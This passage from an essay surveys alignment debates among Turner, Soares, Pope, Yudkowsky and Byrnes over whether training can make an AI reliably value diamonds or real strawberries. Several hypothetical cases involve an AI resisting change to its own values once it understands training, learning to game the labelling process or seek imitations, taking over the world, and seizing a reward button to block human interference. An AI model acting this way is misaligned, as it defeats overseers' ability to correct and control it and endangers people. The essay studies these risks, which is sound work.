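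3. The trainers reward it for approaching diamonds. They also swap in other objects and penalise it for approaching those.
4. They give it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess games, with a diamond at the end of each.
5. The agent becomes able to think about its own training. It realises that it would get fewer diamonds if it stopped wanting them, so it protects that motive.

The order matters because at step 3 the agent doesn't yet understand the training process, so it can't pretend to want diamonds to get through it. By the time it does understand, its diamond motive already earns rewards, which leaves little pressure for another concept to take over. If this is right, it would answer Yudkowsky's worry that an agent could learn the intended concept and later switch to a concept about the labeller.

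Turner thinks an occasional mistaken reward would do little harm. A critic disagreed, because Turner's story assumes that the agent is rewarded exactly when a diamond is present. A large, varied dataset would probably contain errors, and the agent might learn the labelling process instead. Both could be right under different conditions, since mistaken rewards matter less if the agent's motive is settled before it can predict the mistakes.

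In the story, the AI takes over the world, kills everyone and makes a huge number of diamonds. Turner counts this as a success because he is only asking whether training could make an AI value diamonds. He calls the story plausible, but not his best guess about how AGI will arrive. He also leaves some problems open. For example, if an agent that thinks it is a robot discovers that it is running on many servers, it is unclear whether its wish to be "near" diamonds would still make sense.

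Soares doubted that the plan would work. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, the trainers would need tasks that reward thinking, and those tasks would also create drives to understand the world or use memory efficiently. The intended drive might turn into several others, such as liking glittering things, cut stones or being close to diamonds.

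He also thought it would be hard to predict which drives would survive once the agent reflected on them. He gave the example of someone who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger now, but the person might decide on reflection that the unease was right.

Turner replied that his harder tasks do require thinking, and that he expects the agent to develop other drives too. But if the agent still has a strong drive for diamonds when it resolves the conflicts between its drives, he sees no reason why it would accept a future without diamonds. Another commenter suspected that reflection would favour the drives most closely connected to planning, such as a drive for power. Other drives might become like the urge to eat ice cream when you see it, which you have to plan around but don't consider important.

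Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, took a position between them. He told Soares that an agent with a jumble of drives mostly aimed at some target might or might not end up pursuing it. Soares replied that one might reach about 90% confidence on this point, but doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%. His pessimism about AI also rests on several other arguments.

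Turner and Soares also disagree about what the exercise should achieve. Soares wants to learn how to aim an idealised mind at one precise target, so an AI that makes some diamonds while pursuing many other goals would teach him little. Turner thinks it is very unnatural to build an agent that cares only about diamonds.

Turner's less demanding target is enough for Sally because she won't mind if the agent also enjoys chess. But Soares's worry about glittering things still applies, since an agent that liked shiny red objects might be satisfied with a wax strawberry.

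The game experiments offer some support for both Soares's and Turner's views. The maze agent preferred colour to shape, which fits Soares's worry about unintended drives. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun training levels helped, which suggests that Turner's swapped objects could too. But none of these agents could reflect on its motives. An agent trained as in the story that could revise its own motives and still kept seeking real diamonds in unfamiliar situations would be evidence against Soares's view. If agents trained with many decoys usually came to prefer glitter, that would count against Turner's.

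### Evolution, ice cream and wax fruit

Yudkowsky often uses human evolution as evidence that training can't reliably control what a mind wants. Quintin Pope, another proponent of shard theory, rejects the comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope argues that evolution could shape people's learning processes and reward circuits, but couldn't directly edit what each person learned to value. Ancestral humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have learned to value it. Training, by contrast, directly changes the part of a network that makes decisions, and the network will probably have the relevant concept at the time.

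In Yudkowsky's example, people evolved to want foods like honey and strawberries, and then came to like ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment. Pope's explanation is that eating ice cream activates the brain's reward circuits, so people want to eat it again. He sees no mysterious gap between training and values here. His lesson for AI is not to reward bad actions. He concedes that this may be difficult, especially when the reward function is a trained model whose exact behaviour its makers don't know.

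The trainer can follow this advice only for imitations she recognises. If Pope is right, rewarding an agent for bringing a wax strawberry should make it more inclined to bring another, so it is very important to catch imitations during training.

Pope also thinks that how easily a network learns a behaviour depends roughly on how many examples of it exist. He objects to the strawberry duplication task partly because there are no examples of anyone doing it. Sally's errand should be much easier by this measure, because people often buy, pick and write about real strawberries. Examples of people choosing correctly between a strawberry and a nearly perfect imitation are much rarer. If agents with plenty of good examples and no rewards for imitations still learned to pursue imitations, that would count against Pope's view.

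Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from human development will carry over to AI so well. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he and the writer Scott Alexander discuss why someone might adopt a value instead of merely complying with it. Alexander asks whether researchers could find out which features of a mind and its training data make the difference. Yudkowsky expects everything Alexander has named to go wrong at the same time, along with several other things. He doesn't think it would be enough even if three of them worked exactly as they do in children.

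This makes his view hard to test with partial successes. Stronger evidence against it would be AI systems that learned very differently from children but reliably kept the intended goals, even when they could safely abandon them.

### Connecting a concept to a motive

In the discussion of an earlier version of Barnett's argument, Byrnes described a world-model with a trillion unlabelled nodes, of which 4,000 represent human values. He argued that even if the right nodes exist, the designer needs a "hook" that connects them to the agent's motivation. Barnett answered that the designer could ask the model questions in English. The designer can then get an answer without searching the network, but Barnett agreed that this doesn't motivate the model to pursue those values.

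One of Byrnes's suggestions is to present the model with the words for the concept and connect its motivation to the nodes that respond. For Sally's errand, the words could be "a real strawberry". The designer wouldn't need to label thousands of objects, but she would have to trust that the active nodes represented the fruit and not, say, pictures of it or conversations about it. An agent that still didn't pursue strawberries after its motivation was connected to the right nodes would be evidence against this approach.

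She would also have to decide how long to keep adjusting the agent's desires, a dilemma Byrnes describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). If training keeps changing the desires to fit the reward, the agent may come to want whatever produces reward, including outcomes the designer rewarded by mistake. If training stops early, the agent may keep a crude or accidental desire that generalises badly.

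*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) considers a much simpler motive. If a designer connected the reward to a physical button, Byrnes expects the agent would generally learn to want people to press it, much as someone can become addicted to a drug. The designer could then offer to press the button if the agent brought Sally a strawberry. The agent wouldn't need to care about strawberries, and this might work while people controlled the button and could check the fruit.

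Byrnes thinks that making the button the goal would be a terrible plan for a very powerful AI, because the AI would want to seize the button and stop people from interfering. The small robot that runs over and presses the labeller's button poses the same danger, except that here the designer has chosen the button as the goal. Byrnes's prediction would look doubtful if agents of the kind he studies learned exactly how the button produced reward, experienced this repeatedly, and still showed no interest in having it pressed.
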